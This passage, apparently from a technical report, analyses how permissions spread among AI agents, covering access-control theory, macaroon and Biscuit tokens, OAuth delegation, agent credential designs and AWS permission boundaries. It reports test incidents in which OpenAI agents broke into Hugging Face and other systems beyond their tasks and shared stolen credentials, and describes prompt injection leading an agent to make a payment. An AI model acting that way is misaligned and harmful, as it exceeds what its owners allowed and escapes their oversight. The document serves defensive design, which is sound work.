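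"RepliBench: Evaluating the Autonomous Replication Capabilities of Language Models" tested five models on 20 groups of tasks and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could start machines at cloud providers, but they struggled with "know your customer" checks, which require new customers to prove their identity.

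Those results are now largely out of date. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported a 60% success rate on its replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. It still thought models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions, but stronger models have appeared since.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got a machine without opening an account or passing an identity check, the step that RepliBench's models found hardest. They took over a machine that a customer had already rented from the cloud provider Modal, and by 9 July they could run any command on it. OpenAI writes that the customer's application did not require a login. Modal's own systems remained secure, and any checks it makes on new customers would not have helped, because the customer was genuine. A model's score on identity checks is therefore weak evidence of whether it can obtain a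 machine by other means.

### What the incidents say about ordinary use

All these incidents occurred in tests. OpenAI was measuring the most its models could do, so it ran its tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Some agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board.

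Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of ExploitGym. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, it found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the production system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions) and the production harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). OpenAI refers to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another. It also tested auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

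This is substantial counter-evidence. The models that broke into Hugging Face might behave quite differently when customers use them, and simple instructions may explain much of the difference. However, OpenAI reports the reduction without the underlying rates, and METR agreed not to assess safeguards, so nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

It is also unclear how a hundredfold reduction would have affected a group of agents. It would have cut the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face to about seven. With so few, the message board might never have formed, and METR doubts that agents working alone could have reached some of the group's milestones. But METR credits a single agent with finding both the exposed tokens and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. If agents can share credentials, one that misbehaves can give the others access they would not have sought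 themselves.

The test also counts only attacks on systems outside the task, which are just part of what matters to someone like the pottery shop's owner. Her agent could open a second hosting account that she didn't want, or create a key that never expires, by using ordinary commands and without attacking anything. A safeguard that looks for hacking would probably not stop it.

Her agent could easily face the kind of obstacle that set off the first events in May, since files go missing and links fail in everyday work too. An agent with a payment method and a catalogue of services has more ways around such problems than one in a sandbox, though production safeguards may well keep it from breaking into anything. No published figures show how often an agent in ordinary use creates an account, key or machine that its user did not intend. To find out, a company would have to compare what its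 agents created with what their users had asked for, but the services where the agents signed up hold many of the records it would need.

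## Whether the spread of permissions can be predicted in advance

An owner who can't count what her agent has created might try to work out beforehand what permissions it could ever gain. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1970s as the safety question: given the current permissions and the rules for changing them, can a particular principal ever obtain a particular permission? If the answer is reliably no, she has one less thing to watch for. The early researchers were thinking of people and programs sharing one computer, but their results depend only on the rules, so they apply equally well to agents sharing a cloud account.

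### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) records permissions in a table called the access matrix. The table has a row for each subject (the paper's word for a principal) and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, since one subject can hold permissions over another. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object.

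Commands change the matrix. Each has a list of conditions and a list of operations, which the system carries out in order if the matrix contains every right named in the conditions. There are only six operations: enter a right in a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject and destroy an object. Commands contain no loops, and their conditions can require a right to be present but not absent.

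In the paper's example, any process can create a file and become its owner, and an owner can give others the right to read, write or execute the file. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, then lets Joe execute the first and read the second. Four commands produce this matrix:

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | | | own | own |
| **Joe** | | | execute | read |

A right leaks if some sequence of commands would enter it in a cell that lacked it. Sam can let others read Data, so a useful test checks whether they could get that right without him. Harrison and colleagues therefore delete trusted subjects from the matrix before checking for leaks. Once Sam is removed, nobody can pass on the right to read Data, because only a file's owner can do that and no command transfers ownership.

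### Why creation makes the question hard

That answer took one sentence, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of instructions. It was already known that no program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof shows how an access matrix can imitate any such machine:

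1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the subject where the machine is reading.
4. Each instruction becomes a command that checks for the right symbol and state, replaces the symbol, and moves the state to a neighbouring subject.
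5. If the machine moves past the last cell used so far, the command creates a new subject and adds it to the chain.

The right that represents the final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide every safety question could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Step 5 needs commands that create subjects. Without creation, the matrix can't grow, and a program could in principle check every arrangement the matrix can reach, though this may take far too long. Ten subjects and 20 objects (including the subjects) make 200 cells, and with four kinds of right there are 2^800 ways to fill them. Harrison and colleagues show that the problem without creation is complete for polynomial space, a class whose hardest problems probably take exponential time. They add that every real system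 limits the number of objects, which makes the question decidable but not easy. A cloud provider's cap on the number of machines in an account has the same effect.

They also found that creation does little harm if every command performs just one operation. No command can then both create a subject and give it rights, so creating many subjects achieves no more than creating one. If a leak is possible, it needs at most g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1 commands, where g is the number of kinds of right and s and o are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start.

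In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in that argument. It ignores deletions, but under the original paper's definition, deleting a right and then restoring it counts as a leak. Their corrected proof shows that the question has the complexity originally claimed. They also suggest defining a leak by comparing each cell with the starting matrix, which is closer to what an owner wants to know, and show that the general question is still undecidable under that definition.

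The one-operation case is too restrictive for the pottery shop, because starting a machine under a service account creates a principal and gives it permissions in a single step. Even Sam's command for creating a file has two operations, since it also makes him the owner.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reviews other restrictions that later researchers tried. Forbidding all deletion doesn't make the question decidable, even if each command tests for at most two rights, but it does if each command tests for only one. The question is also decidable in a class of systems with two restrictions on creation. The first is that a new subject never has more rights than its creator. The second is that if subjects of one type can create subjects of another, the second type can't create the first, either directly or through its descendants. A main agent that launches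 workers could satisfy both restrictions. The pottery shop violates the first, because its machine can read backups that the agent can't.

### The take-grant model

Another approach is to choose rules that allow the question to be answered quickly. The textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, in *Foundational Results*, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with the first system of this kind, also in 1976. Lipton and Snyder (1977) followed with *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, and Snyder (1980) gives a fuller treatment in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

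The model is a graph in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Subjects can act, while objects such as files are passive. Besides ordinary rights such as reading, there are two special rights, take and grant. A subject x can change the graph in four ways:

- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over a third party z.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
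- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights that it has over y.

A small graph, adapted from one of Snyder's, shows how these rules combine. An agent has the grant right over a helper, and the helper can read an archive:

agent —grant→ helper —read→ archive

The agent can give rights to the helper but has no take right over it, so the archive looks out of reach. But if the helper cooperates, four steps are enough:

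1. The agent creates a folder and has the take and grant rights over it.
2. The agent gives the helper the grant right over the folder.
3. The helper gives the folder the right to read the archive. In practice, this could mean saving a key there.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

So rights can travel against the direction of a grant arrow, and Bishop gives a similar sequence for take arrows. When the graph contains only subjects, a subject can therefore obtain a right exactly when a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing either way, connects it to a subject that already has that right.

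A program can check this by marking the subject's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. It handles each point and arrow only a fixed number of times, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Passive objects can't carry out a step themselves, and paths through them work only if the arrows follow certain patterns, but the running time remains linear.

The model puts no limit on creation, but the program needs only the current graph. A new subject or object starts out connected only to its creator, so it can help rights move between parts of the graph that were already connected, as the folder did, but it can't join parts that weren't.

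The test assumes that everyone cooperates. This assumption is more plausible for agents than it may sound, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared credentials during the attack on Hugging Face. But it also leads to many alarms. If one administrator can grant rights to every employee, all the employees are connected, and the answer to almost every question is yes. An analyst can leave out the administrator, as with Sam, but the result then depends on the administrator behaving well. Snyder offers two finer measures: whether somebody can obtain a right without any original holder granting it, and how many subjects would have to take part.

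### What the theorems imply for a designer

The undecidability theorem rules out a single method for predicting how permissions will spread in every system, but it leaves open the possibility of prediction in some systems. Harrison and colleagues also show that no method works for some particular sets of rules. But they compare the problem to ambiguity in grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet the designers of programming languages mostly choose grammars for which a simple test can tell.

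Tripunitara and Li give an example in which the spread of permissions is easy to predict. Alice owns a file, and subjects can create files, destroy them and transfer ownership. The only command that grants the right to read requires the giver to have it already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody ever will, however many subjects and files are created.

A company designing a permission system for agents can look for rules like these, such as attenuation. A system that enforced attenuation throughout would be much easier to analyse than the pottery shop's cloud account.

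However, these theorems are about models. Bishop calls a model safe if it can't reach a state where the forbidden transfer occurs, and calls a real system secure only if its model is safe and the software implements that model correctly. Analyzing Artifactory's intended rules would not have revealed the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

### Intermediaries that act on request

Even in flawless software, authority can exceed permission. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) gives the example of Alice, who can write to a password file, and Bob, who can't. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks, he can change the file through her, but the access matrix will never show him having permission to write to it.

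Miller's own model, the object-capability model, makes such paths easier to follow. A program can affect something only if it has a reference to it, and the reference both identifies the thing and permits its use. Bob can come to have a reference to Carol in just four ways:

| Route | How Bob gets access to Carol | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | He has it when the analysis begins | The owner gives the agent its first role |
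| Parenthood | Bob creates Carol | The agent starts a machine |
| Endowment | Alice, who has access to Carol, creates Bob and gives it to him at birth | The agent launches the page designer with the publishing key |
| Introduction | Alice, who has access to both, sends Bob a reference to Carol | The agent later sends a key to a subagent that is already running |

The four routes imply that, in Miller's words, "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of programs with no references between them can never reach each other. If a single program connects them, everything that passes between them depends on that program.

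An analyst can assume that that program will do anything its references allow, which is safe but leads her to reject many harmless arrangements. Or she can take its behaviour into account and get a tighter limit. Miller's example is a forwarder of about a dozen lines that passes Bob's messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Anyone who reads the code can see that it never gives Bob a direct reference to Carol. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these limits.

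The forwarder also shows why a list of permissions can mislead. If an administrator lists everyone with permission to use Carol, Bob won't appear, because he only has permission to use the forwarder. Alice was sensible to give him restricted access, but doing so hid him from the administrator.

The tighter limit is rarely available when the intermediary is an AI agent, because nobody can read a language model's weights and establish that it will refuse every improper request. A cautious analyst therefore has to assume that the agent might use any of its permissions for anyone who can send it text, including a stranger who emails it. The analyst can set a tighter limit by putting ordinary software between the agent and the resource, such as a program that rejects refund requests above $50. The limit then depends on a program she can inspect.

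*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Miller's approach to skills, which are extensions that give an agent new abilities. The paper offers a proof that a skill can't gain authority beyond what follows from the capabilities it declares, if its environment enforces the capability rules. That is a large condition because, according to the paper, skills for the popular agent framework OpenClaw run with all of the agent's system privileges, and Anthropic's skills have no formal capability model to constrain them at runtime.

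The accompanying scanner raised no false alarms on a benchmark of 540 skills, half of them malicious. Its reported score implies that it missed about 20 of the 270 malicious ones. These misses don't necessarily contradict the proof, since a skill can do harm with capabilities it openly declares.

### Cloud policies and the provider's border

Cloud providers already use automated reasoning on the narrower question of which requests an access policy allows. Amazon Web Services' IAM Access Analyzer translates policies into logical formulas that describe the allowed requests by who makes them, the action, the resource and the conditions. A program called a solver then looks for a request that fits the formula.

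An administrator who edits a policy can use the solver to check that the new version allows nothing extra. The solver looks for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every possible request, whereas testing covers only a sample. The same method can check whether a subagent's policy stays within its parent's. The undecidability theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns sequences of commands and the formula describes a single decision under fixed policies.

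But fixed policies are also the solver's main limitation. It could confirm that the pottery agent's role doesn't allow it to read the backups, yet miss that the agent could reach them through a new machine. To catch this, the owner needs a tool that follows the steps from one identity to another. Principal Mapper, an open-source tool from the security company NCC Group, draws the users and roles in an AWS account as a graph. It adds an arrow wherever one can act as another, for example by starting a machine under its role, and then searches for paths to administrator rights. This resembles the take-grant search, although the graph covers only the kinds of step its developers thought to include.

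Both tools work by reading policies, so they can't trace permissions beyond the provider's own systems. If the owner allowed the hosting company's AWS account to read the shop's photographs, Access Analyzer could report that an outside account had access, but not which of the hosting company's employees, programs or customers could use it, because the hosting company's own systems determine that. It also couldn't report anything about the shop's account at the hosting company, because that account has no AWS policy.

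Better tools wouldn't remove this border. Miller points out that the capability rules hold only within a platform that everyone concerned relies on. Between platforms that don't rely on each other, a participant can't verify what protection the other side uses or whom it is connected to. The other side can describe its safeguards, but the participant has to decide whether to believe it.

Bearer tokens also pass between systems as ordinary text. In Miller's model, permissions don't control access to data, so anyone who can learn or work out a number can have it, even if it is somebody's private key. Two parties that can exchange messages over the internet can therefore exchange credentials, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, and the cloud provider's graph will not show the exchange.

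The owner can find out in advance whether her agent can reach systems that the analysis doesn't cover. The pottery shop's tester can reach them through its browser. Under a cautious analysis, she can conclude only that the agent might gain more permissions there. To rule that out, she has to take the browser away or restrict it to sites that she is confident won't open an account, issue a key or pass messages to somebody who will.

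## Tokens that can only be narrowed when passed on

Attenuation makes the spread of permissions easy to predict only if something enforces it. An owner can tell her agent to pass on less than it holds, but the agent may ignore her. Some tokens enforce attenuation by letting a holder add restrictions but not remove any.

The guarantee follows by induction. Let Aₙ be the set of requests that the nth token in the chain allows, with A₀ for the first token, and let L be the set of actions the owner is willing to allow. Attenuation means that each token's set lies within the one before it, so Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ. If Aₙ ⊆ L, then Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ L as well. So if A₀ ⊆ L, every token in the chain stays within L, however long the chain gets and whoever joins it.

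Chains can also merge when a subagent holds two tokens and can use both. If both tokens descend from the owner's grant, everything they allow together still lies within L. The induction doesn't cover a token that came from somebody else.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token that carries a list of caveats, which are conditions that a request must meet, such as "operation = read". A chain of HMAC signatures protects the list. An HMAC is a short string computed from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can compute it, but recovering the key from the result isn't feasible.

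The service that issues the macaroon has a secret root key, K. It gives the macaroon an identifier and computes the first signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Whoever adds a caveat computes a new signature, using the old one as the key:

sₙ₊₁ = HMAC(sₙ, new caveat)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature.

Suppose the pottery shop's cloud provider issues storage keys as macaroons. The agent passes its key to the page designer with a caveat that limits it to the photographs. The page designer adds a caveat that allows only reading and passes the key to a subagent that resizes pictures. The subagent adds a caveat that ends access at six o'clock and passes the key to an outside compression service.

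| Holder | Caveats in its token | Signature in its token |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | None | s₀ = HMAC(K, "key 17") |
| Page designer | folder = photos | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder = photos") |
| Resizer | folder = photos; operation = read | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read") |
| Compression service | folder = photos; operation = read; time < 18:00 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 18:00") |

When the compression service requests a photograph at half past five, the provider looks up K, recomputes the signatures in order and compares the last one with the signature in the token. It then checks each caveat against the request. All three hold, so it sends the photograph.

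If the compression service tries to overwrite the photograph instead, the caveat "operation = read" fails. Deleting that caveat doesn't help, because the provider would then compute HMAC(s₁, "time < 18:00"), which doesn't match s₃. The compression service would need s₁ to forge the matching signature, but it has only s₃. It can add "operation = read or write", but every caveat must hold, and the earlier one still allows only reading.

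*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) defines this property as a game in which an attacker may collect any number of macaroons, including from holders who work together. The attacker wins by producing a valid macaroon that is neither one it collected nor an extension of one. López-Alt proves that an attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning if the underlying cryptography is sound. The resizer and the compression service therefore gain nothing by pooling their tokens, since the resizer's token already allows everything the compression service's token does.

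Narrowing a token restricts only the recipient's copy. The agent still has the original token. If it keeps the original in a file the page designer can read, such as the `.env` file that Stripe's tool writes, the page designer can use that token instead of the narrowed one.

The holders in this example narrow their tokens without contacting the provider. This is convenient for an agent that launches dozens of short-lived helpers, but the provider doesn't learn who has copies, which makes the tokens harder to withdraw.

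A caveat can also require proof from another party. The agent could give the page designer a token that works only with fresh approval from the owner, which a separate approval service collects:

1. The agent chooses a random key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The approval service can decrypt one, which also contains the condition to check. The storage provider can decrypt the other.
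2. The page designer sends the first copy to the approval service. If the owner approves, the service uses the random key to make a second macaroon, which might expire after five minutes.
3. The page designer sends both macaroons to the storage provider, which decrypts its own copy of the key and uses it to check the second.

The storage provider doesn't need a relationship with the approval service. Before sending the second macaroon, the page designer's software ties it to the first so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse the approval elsewhere.

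The Python Package Index, which distributes software, and the hosting company Fly.io issue macaroons as API tokens. But Madden (2024), in a talk on combining macaroons with OAuth, lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

### Biscuit tokens

Checking a macaroon requires the root key, which can also be used to forge macaroons, so in practice only the service that issued a macaroon can safely check it. Public-key signatures avoid this problem by using a private key to sign and a public key to verify. Birgisson and colleagues outline a variant that uses them but warn that it takes more computation. On their 2.33 GHz processor, an RSA signature (a common public-key type) took 458 microseconds and generating a new pair of RSA keys took 54 milliseconds, while an HMAC took about 3 microseconds.

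Biscuit is an open-source token format that uses public-key signatures. A token consists of signed blocks, and each block contains the public key needed to check the next:

1. The issuer writes the first block, which lists the initial permissions and includes a new public key. It signs the block with its own private key and gives the holder the token, together with the private key that matches the new public key.
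2. To narrow the token, the holder adds a block with restrictions and another new public key. It signs the block with the private key it received, then passes on the longer token with the newest private key in place of the old one.
3. Any service that has the issuer's public key can check the first block, then use the key in each block to check the next.

The recipient can't remove the last block and continue from the one before, because it doesn't have the earlier private key. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can extend it.

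Biscuit expresses restrictions in a form of Datalog, a logic language of facts and rules. For example, the resizer's block might contain `check if operation("read")`. The service adds facts about the request, such as the operation and the time, and refuses the request if any check in any block fails. By default, the first block and the service's own rules ignore facts from later blocks, so a holder can't gain permissions by adding a block with a false fact, such as that it is an administrator.

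### OAuth token exchange

Most web services use OAuth, and the holder of an ordinary OAuth token usually can't narrow it directly. The holder can instead ask the authorization server, which issues the tokens, for a different one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020), or RFC 8693, is the internet standard for this. A program sends the server a subject token, which identifies the party it wants to act for. It can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. The server checks them and issues a new token.

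The new token can work by impersonation, in which case it looks as though the subject were acting in person, or by delegation, in which case it names both parties. Delegation tokens record the actor in a field called `act`, and each earlier actor can appear inside the later one. After two exchanges, the database builder's token might include:

```
"sub": "owner",
"act": { "sub": "database-builder",
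         "act": { "sub": "agent" } }
```

This resembles a delegation graph, but the standard treats only the outermost actor as relevant to access decisions. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier actors are informational only and that the standard doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path. The field also records only the actors' identities, according to *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), so it would show that the agent came before the database builder, but not what the agent had allowed the database builder to do.

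The authorization server sets the new token's permissions, so attenuation depends on the server's policy. An organisation that runs its own server can configure it to narrow permissions at every exchange and, unlike the issuer of a macaroon, can see each exchange as it happens. If the policy allows too much, the token's cryptography won't prevent the server from issuing an overly broad token.

In February 2026, the OAuth working group received a report of a possible weakness, which the report called "delegation chain splicing" (quoted in a reply by Ayesha, 2026), in which an intermediary combines tokens from two unrelated jobs. Suppose a translation agent works for the pottery owner on Monday and for a stranger's agent on Tuesday. It keeps the owner's token and later presents it as the subject token, with the stranger's agent as the actor. The server checks each token separately, finds both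 valid, and issues a properly signed token that lists the stranger's agent as acting for the owner, although she never delegated anything to that agent.

The attack requires a dishonest or compromised intermediary and a server that doesn't check whether the two tokens belong together. RFC 8693 defines an optional field, `may_act`, that lets a subject token name who may act for the subject. Members of the working group's mailing list discussed a similar check, but one noted that it isn't sufficient. The server must also verify that the intermediary has the right to delegate further, or the intermediary can ask for a token naming the wrong agent. Exact matching is also awkward because a busy agent may run as dozens of copies with different names.

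Several proposals would fill these gaps. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to preserve and check the chain of actors, and Liu and colleagues want to record more than identities. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across token types. All three are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless replaced. The June version of Prasad's draft, *OAUTH-ACTOR-CHAIN* (Prasad, 2026), expires on 17 December 2026.

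### Designs made for agents

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed a delegation credential that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in. A user can issue separate credentials for different purposes, so a service could refuse to let an assistant use the user's work documents to fill in a personal form.

According to Surapani and colleagues, the Agent Identity Protocol puts an agent's identity, its narrowed permissions and a record of how it got them into one chain of tokens. It covers agents' calls to tools and their messages to one another. In *INTERSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that the protocol narrows permissions the way Biscuit does. They object that such designs evaluate rules at each call, and argue that the limits should be fixed in signed credentials from the start. That contrast seems overstated, since Biscuit's restrictions are signed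 too. Their alternative is a framework, and they leave its detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers.

AgentCap (Suresh and Gao, 2026, *AGENTCAP*) has been tested in more detail. A program outside the model checks every tool call the agent proposes. If the call fits the policy, the program issues a signed token for one action on one resource, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. A second program checks the token before the call reaches the tool.

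An agent can delegate its token to a subagent in the same session if the new token satisfies five conditions:

- the action is the same;
- the resource is the same;
- the number of uses is no greater;
- the expiry is no later;
- the number of further delegations allowed is smaller.

The last condition limits the length of every chain. The first two make delegation less flexible than with macaroons, because an agent with a token for all the photographs can't narrow it to a single folder. The subagent would need a new token from the policy program.

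In Suresh and Gao's controlled scenarios, agents tried nine times to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, and AgentCap rejected every attempt. Checking a single token took a median of 80 microseconds, and checking a chain of three delegations took 151, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond. The speed is useful evidence, but nine attempts are far too few to show how well the delegation rules would withstand a determined attacker.

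Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep the limits out of the token. Their system maintains a graph of users, agents, resources and delegations, and consults it at every request. It lets an agent use a resource only if three things are true:

- some human has permission to use the resource;
- a chain of currently valid delegations leads from that human to the agent;
- the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the resource belongs.

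Ibrahim and Li prove by induction that the system never grants an agent access unless all three conditions hold. But this limits the agent to a human's permissions, which is weaker than limiting it to the permissions of the agent that delegated to it. The pottery owner can delete her entire shop, but she doesn't want the page designer to be able to. To narrow access at each step, somebody has to define which scopes are smaller than which others, and Ibrahim and Li leave that to each organisation.

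In tests on simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, the system's median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Adding agents to the graph raised the median time by at most 32%, but more than doubled the average time in the largest cases, so some checks must have become much slower.

| Design | Who can narrow access | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | Any holder | In use; no formal standard |
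| Biscuit | Any holder, unless the token is sealed | Open-source software |
| OAuth token exchange | The authorization server | Published standard |
| Actor chains for OAuth | The authorization server | Internet-Drafts |
| Credential of South and colleagues | The user who signs it | Research proposal |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Any holder | Early proposal |
| AgentCap | Any holder the policy allows to delegate; uses, lifetime and further delegations only | Research prototype |
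| Graph of Ibrahim and Li | Whoever sets the delegations and scopes | Research prototype |

The large cloud providers offer coarser controls for agents. Amazon's permissions for its Bedrock agents restrict which categories of tool an agent may call, and Google's agent builder ties a credential to each tool. Surapani and colleagues consider these controls the closest deployed equivalent to checking each call. But the service being called receives the agent's identity without the limits that the human set or the task that justifies the call.

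### Restrictions that a service can't interpret

A caveat works only if the service that checks it can interpret it. Suppose the agent adds "only for the spring sale" to a storage token, but the storage provider can't tell which photographs belong to the sale. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, the service refuses a request unless it has confirmed every caveat. This protects the owner but makes the token useless. The agent will probably leave the caveat out, and the page designer will get access to every photograph. A service that ignored unfamiliar caveats would be worse, because the holder would believe in a limit that didn't exist.

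The reverse problem arises when a service adds an operation. If a storage service allows only reading, nobody has a reason to add "operation = read" to a token. If the service later introduces deletion, old tokens without that caveat may allow it. Birgisson and colleagues recommend refusing the new operation to old tokens, or recording in each token which version of the service it covers.

Owners mostly state their limits in ordinary language. A person who writes "triage these tickets" has described a goal, and somebody still has to work out which records the agent may read, whom it may contact and when its access should end. An OAuth scope such as `files.read` contains none of this, as Surapani and colleagues observe. Token exchange and macaroons can both preserve a precise limit through ten delegations, but only if someone has specified that limit first.

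South and colleagues propose translating the user's instructions into access rules that a person can review. A comparison by Suresh and Gao suggests that automatic translation is difficult. On the AgentDojo benchmark, they tested AgentCap against Progent, in which the language model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks under Progent and 78% under AgentCap. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because the model hadn't anticipated the values they would need. AgentCap blocked fewer because it accepts any value that a trusted source, such as the user's request, supports. But somebody has to write AgentCap's policy for each kind of work. Suresh and Gao wrote theirs from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, and a small business may have nobody who can do that.

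A model that writes its own limits can also make them too loose. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may lead such a model to request broader permissions than the user intended. Every later token could then be narrowed correctly, but from a starting point outside L.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also contained the billing records. When a user who had no permission to change those records asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote them. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority for their own purposes.

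Agents are unusually easy to confuse because they receive instructions and untrusted material in the same form. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request, without mentioning that the task was only to read, to a finance subagent, which has a valid payment credential and makes the payment.

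Narrowed tokens would prevent this if the finance subagent's only credential were a read-only token from the agent. They wouldn't help if the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices, because the agent would then need permission to pay, and a forged invoice could lead it to pay the wrong recipient.

The same thing can happen between an agent and its own subagents. Suppose the page designer, which has a token for the photographs, asks the main agent to delete an old database. If the main agent uses its own cloud role, the database is deleted at the page designer's request even though every token was narrowed correctly. The main agent could avoid this by using the page designer's token for anything the page designer requests. The storage provider would then refuse the deletion. But the main agent has to keep track of whose request it is carrying out, which is difficult when all the requests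 arrive as text in one conversation.

AgentCap has a partial remedy. Its policy can mark sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, and require them to come from a trusted source like the user's instructions. A recipient that appears only in an untrusted message fails the check. Suresh and Gao report how often attacks hidden in such material succeeded with and without AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
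|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% |

With the protection in place, agents completed between 3 and 12 percentage points fewer tasks even without an attack. Some attacks still succeeded because the attacker wanted only a misleading answer, which involves no tool call to block. Others succeeded because the policy had failed to mark a sensitive detail or an untrusted source. Suresh and Gao ran each test once, using attacks from the benchmarks, so the zeros don't show whether the protection would stop an attacker who had studied the policy and was looking for an unmarked detail.

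Ibrahim and Li rely on separating agents. In their example, a subagent that reads documents finds an instruction to publish a company's code but can't obey because it has no access to the code. But a planning agent can delegate that access to a different subagent. If the planner reads a summary that repeats the malicious instruction and treats it as legitimate, it may grant the access itself, and the resulting chain of delegation will lead properly back to a human.

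### Accounts outside the chain

When the pottery shop's tester uses its browser to open an account with another hosting company, that company issues a new first token, which the owner's cloud token does not affect. Even if the agent narrows the new token every time it passes it on, the induction fails at its first step because nobody has checked that the account's permissions lie within L.

The agent-specific designs have the same boundary. AgentCap assumes that every action goes through its own tool interface, and its developers leave delegation across separately run systems to future work. Ibrahim and Li assume a central authority that all the agents can consult. A proposed IETF standard, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026), was in its final comment period in May. It would preserve identity and permissions when a request moves between organisations that use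 OAuth. But it wouldn't help with an ordinary sign-up page, which doesn't require proof of delegation.

An agent that steals a signing key can also start a new chain of tokens, even inside a system the owner thought she had covered. The agents that took Artifactory's signing key in July 2026 used it to create an administrator token from scratch. Restrictions on the tokens they already held would not have limited the new one. With public-key tokens, the services that check tokens don't need the signing key, so a break-in at one of them wouldn't expose it. But the issuer still has to store the key, and Artifactory issued its own tokens, so a break-in there could still expose it.

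## Permission ceilings on the identities an agent creates

A cloud role that can create other roles is a little like a signing key, because its holder can write a new set of permissions from scratch. If an owner forbids her agent to create roles, though, the agent will probably run programs that need separate roles under one broad role. A web shop, for example, may need one role for the program that resizes pictures and another for the program that sends receipts.

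Amazon Web Services (AWS) met this problem with human developers. AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* describes how central security teams used to write every role and couldn't keep up with requests. AWS's *Delegate Permission Management to Employees by Using IAM Permissions Boundaries* (2018) announced that customers could use permissions boundaries to let trusted employees manage permissions themselves. A permissions boundary is a policy that caps what a user or role may do but grants no permissions on its own.

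### How AWS combines its limits

An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny actions. Five things determine what a role can do:

- **I**, the actions that the role's own identity policies allow.
- **B**, the actions that its permissions boundary allows.
- **O**, the actions that organisation policies allow. A company with several AWS accounts can use these to cap every principal in an account.
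- **S**, the actions that a session policy allows. This narrows one temporary login to the role, and whoever requests the login supplies it.
- **D**, the actions that any of these policies explicitly denies.

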